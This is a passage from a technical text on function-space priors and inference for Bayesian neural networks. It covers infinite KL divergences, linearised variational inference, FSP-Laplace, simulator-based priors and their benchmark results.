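The last term measures differences between weight settings that compute the same function. It is never negative and has no effect on predictions. Removing it raises the lower bound by exactly its value.

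If q covers only one of the equivalent copies of each function for the first section's layer of 128 tanh units, the extra term is 585, because the prior spreads its probability equally over the copies. The single-peak estimate in that section fell short by the same amount. The bound over functions includes this correction without requiring a count of the copies.

The change can also improve the approximate posterior. In the earlier mean-field example, the data determined only one combination of 1,024 weights. Suppose the function depends only on that combination, s = (w₁ + … + w_1024)/√1024, which has prior variance 1 and posterior variance 0.01. Mean-field inference over weights gave s a variance of 0.912, and its bound was 44.9 below log p(D). If every weight had a variance of 0.01, s would have exactly the right distribution, but if the posterior mean is zero, the KL divergence over weights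 would be 1,851. Of this, 1,849 comes from combinations that don't affect the function. The bound over functions omits the 1,849, so it reaches log p(D) exactly.

### An infinite divergence

This argument assumes that the prior and posterior use the same network. Burt and colleagues proved that, under very weak conditions, the KL divergence is infinite when the prior is a Gaussian process.

If a network has k weights, its outputs on k + 1 inputs trace out a surface of at most k dimensions in a space of k + 1 dimensions as the weights vary. A typical Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole space and gives any such surface probability zero. The network's distribution lies entirely on the surface, so the KL divergence is infinite. The lower bound is then minus infinity for every q, and maximising it can't distinguish a good approximation from a bad one. Burt and colleagues proved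 that the divergence is also infinite for two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths.

Sun and colleagues had acknowledged that the divergence could be infinite, but argued that restricting the number of measurement points still gives a useful objective. The wave experiment used 60 measurement points and a network with about a million weights, so the dimension-counting argument did not apply at any single step.

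Burt and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction in Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior and divergence. They compared the exact objective with versions that used a fixed set of points, random sets, and random sets with Sun and colleagues' method of estimating the gradient from samples. All the approximate versions overfitted to some extent, as expected when a finite set understates the divergence. Random sets came closest to the exact posterior, and estimating the gradient from samples generally made the result worse.

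A network can approximate a Gaussian process well even when the KL divergence between their distributions is infinite. The Wasserstein distance, which Tran and colleagues used to match weight priors, can be tiny for the same pair because it depends on how far probability has to move.

### Keeping the divergence finite

One repair takes the prior from weights in the same architecture, so the divergence over functions can't exceed the finite divergence over weights. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, then make it computable by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the mean weights m:

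f(x; w) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Gaussian weights now give Gaussian function values, and the KL divergence at any set of points has a closed form. At each step they take the largest divergence over a few randomly drawn sets. They use the linear approximation only for the KL term and make predictions with the real network.

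Rudner and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The detection columns show how well the networks' uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones (MNIST digits or photographed house numbers). A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Detection of digits | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Detection of house numbers |
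|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.7% | 87.0 | 93.2% | 94.7 |
| Mean-field over weights | 91.0% | 93.1 | 90.0% | 92.1 |
| Over functions, plain single-colour images as measurement points | 93.1% | 96.2 | 93.4% | 94.8 |
| Over functions, related images as measurement points | 93.5% | 99.8 | 93.6% | 98.1 |
| Group of separately trained networks | 92.5% | 89.2 | 95.1% | 98.0 |

The related images were handwritten Japanese characters for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10. They account for most of the gain in detecting house numbers. The prior made the network uncertain at the measurement points, so training on points that resemble unfamiliar images makes it uncertain about those images too. This is a sensible use of unlabelled data, but the result depends on choosing suitable images.

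The method has two weaknesses as a way of stating prior beliefs. The prior still comes from Gaussian weights, so the user can't directly specify functions with a yearly cycle, for example. The linear approximation is also most accurate when the weights vary little, but Rudner and colleagues chose priors with high predictive uncertainty. The model f(x) = w₁w₂x with a prior centred on zero is an extreme case. The derivatives with respect to both weights are zero at the centre, so the linear approximation gives a slope of exactly zero however wide the prior is.

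The other repair keeps the Gaussian process prior and changes the divergence. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) use a regularised KL divergence for function-space inference. They add the same small variance γ in every direction to both distributions, so neither lies entirely on a thin surface.

Suppose the prior makes the function's values at two inputs independent standard normals, but the network can produce only constant functions, whose value is also standard normal. Without γ, the KL divergence is infinite. It is 1.96 with γ = 0.01 and 4.26 with γ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as γ shrinks. With γ > 0, the objective is finite and can rank approximations, but it depends on γ and is not guaranteed to be below log p(D). It can therefore be used to fit a posterior, but it is not a reliable estimate of the marginal likelihood.

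### Most probable weights and most probable functions

Looking for a single best function takes less computation. Ordinary training with weight decay finds the most probable weights, but *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) explains why these weights may not compute the most probable function.

Suppose a model has slope s = e^θ, and θ has a standard normal prior. Before any data, the most probable θ is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But equal steps in θ are smaller steps in s when s is small, which raises the probability density there. The density of s is p(θ)/e^θ, which peaks at θ = −1, where the slope is 0.37. The average slope, which a Bayesian would predict, is 1.65.

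For a network, the same change of variables gives

log p(f_w) = log p(w) − ½ log det E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] + constant,

where E averages over some distribution of inputs. That distribution sets how much a difference between two functions counts at each input, so the most probable function depends on it. Qiu and colleagues remove the dependence on how one writes the weights, but the user has to choose the inputs instead. The posterior predictive and the marginal likelihood need no such choice, because they are averages and not peaks.

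The determinant is also zero at some weights, which makes the density infinite there whatever the data. This happens, for example, when two hidden units have identical incoming weights, because changing the outgoing weight of either one then has the same effect on the function. Almost every network has such weight settings. Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding εI to the matrix inside the determinant. With Gaussian noise, the training inputs as the evaluation points and ε = λ/(βn), the new objective has the same form as MacKay's formula for the log marginal likelihood around w, with the Gauss–Newton curvature, so it favors weights in wide regions of good fit.

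Computing the determinant takes too much computation for large networks, so they approximate it by adding small random noise to the weights and penalising the resulting change in the outputs. The approximate method had a lower error than ordinary training on seven of eight regression data sets. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% and reduced calibration error from 2.6% to 2.1%. On synthetic data with a known prior, the exact method did clearly better than ordinary training, but it underfit badly when they assumed ten times too much noise. They conclude that the difference between the two peaks matters less when the prior is poorly motivated.

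### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, combine a single best function with a Gaussian process prior. They train the network by minimising

−log p(D | f_w) + ½‖f_w − μ‖²,

where μ is the prior mean and the norm comes from the kernel. The squared norm is the same sum Σ c_n²/λ_n that Alberts and Bilionis put into their weight prior. For Brownian motion starting at zero, it is the integral of the squared slope. One cycle of a sine wave between 0 and 1 then has a penalty of 9.9, and ten cycles have a penalty of 987. The penalty applies to one function at a time and doesn't compare two distributions, so the infinite KL divergence never arises.

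The norm rarely has a closed form, so they estimate it from the function's values at measurement points. The estimate is never too high but may be far too low. If the points are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the ten-cycle wave is zero at all of them, so its estimated penalty is also zero. Drawing new points at every step keeps such errors from lasting.

After training, they fit a Gaussian around the final weights. This can't be done directly from the objective because, like Alberts and Bilionis's weight prior, it corresponds to a density with no finite integral. Cinquin and colleagues first replace the network by its linear approximation at the trained weights. The precision matrix of the Gaussian is then

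J(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ J(C) + curvature of the data fit,

where C is a large set of measurement points and K(C, C) holds the prior covariances between them. The first term replaces the λI of a Gaussian weight prior. They never store the full matrix. They keep the few directions in which K(C, C)⁻¹ matters most and compute the curvature only there. Rounding errors can turn near-zero curvature into enormous variance, so they also drop the flattest directions until the posterior variance at the measurement points is no larger than the prior variance.

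The linear approximation's features J come from the trained network, so the Gaussian prior it implies over the weights depends on the labels. A marginal likelihood computed from that prior for model comparison would not be the marginal likelihood of the original Gaussian process.

Two tests used data with well-understood structure. One modeled monthly carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa, with a kernel designed for that series, and the other modeled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico, with a kernel consistent with the physics of fluid flow. In both tests, the networks also had part of this structure built in.

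| Method | CO₂: squared error | CO₂: log likelihood | Currents: squared error | Currents: log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Functional variational inference | 38.38 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.3 |
| Laplace, Gaussian weight prior | 28.26 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Exact Gaussian process | 35.66 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

FSP-Laplace improved greatly on the ordinary Laplace approximation in both tasks. On the carbon dioxide data, its predictions were the most accurate, but all the networks underestimated the noise, and the exact Gaussian process had the best likelihood. Cinquin and colleagues also used FSP-Laplace for Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the maximum of a function using few evaluations. It found better values faster than the ordinary Laplace approximation when there were few input variables, and did about as well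 when there were many.

### Simulators and equations of motion

Function priors are most useful when someone already has a rough theory of the system. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) build a prior from a simulator. For a pendulum, they draw plausible values for parameters such as its mass and length, run the simple equation of motion, and add a draw from a Gaussian process to represent what the equation leaves out, such as friction and air resistance.

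Nobody can write down the density of such a prior, but their inference method needs only its gradient at the measurement points. They estimate the gradient by fitting a Gaussian to sampled function values. A group of networks then moves towards the posterior while a force pushes their predictions apart. The Gaussian fit can misrepresent a prior with two separate kinds of function. A more flexible estimator handled that case but needed up to four times as much computation.

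They tested the method on a pendulum, gene expression in single cells, a greenhouse and a racing car. It predicted well from few data points and matched the best alternatives when data were plentiful. On three of the four systems, the simulator alone was as good a prior as the simulator plus the Gaussian process. On the pendulum, leaving out the Gaussian process made predictions worse once there were many data points, as expected when a prior excludes the real dynamics. For a radio-controlled car learning to park in reverse, the simulator prior roughly halved the number of practice runs.

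The result was less decisive for a model of ship dynamics. Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, train a network to give a ship's rate of change of position, speed and heading, then integrate it forward in time. They multiply the Gaussian weight prior by a penalty that favours smooth dynamics at chosen measurement points. Keeping the weight prior, the remedy suggested earlier for Alberts and Bilionis's density, gives the product a finite integral. The objective omits the product's normalising constant, which doesn't matter for fitting with a fixed kernel but means the objective can't be used to compare kernels.

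On 40 test trajectories from New York harbour, the average position error over the next ten minutes was 2.66 km with the function penalty and 3.03 km without it. The errors varied by about 1.7 km between trajectories, so the improvement is only about one standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The likelihoods were practically equal. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process gave an error of 4.44 km. Measurement points near turns and slowdowns worked better than points spread over typical states.

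### No known kernel for photographs

A user modeling a pendulum or a carbon dioxide record can say which functions are plausible. This is harder for a classifier of photographs, because the user would have to choose a kernel that sets in advance how strongly the outputs for any two photographs should agree. Distance between pixel values is a poor guide, because shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels without changing what it shows.

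Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian process priors are at a disadvantage with high-dimensional inputs such as images, and that it was still unclear in 2024 how to find good function priors for them. Their image results support this. On MNIST, FSP-Laplace and the ordinary Laplace approximation both reached 98.9% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, FSP-Laplace reached 90.9% and the ordinary approximation 89.7%, but how well FSP-Laplace detected unfamiliar images depended mostly on the measurement points. Its detection accuracy was 99.4% when these were images of Japanese characters and 79.7% when they were random inputs, compared with 80.1% for the ordinary approximation.

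Our best knowledge about photographs is still mostly built into network architectures, which is why the untrained convolutional network that Wilson and Izmailov cited was already useful. Rudner and colleagues' method keeps that knowledge because its prior comes from the network itself, but it still requires choosing a distribution over weights, which is difficult.
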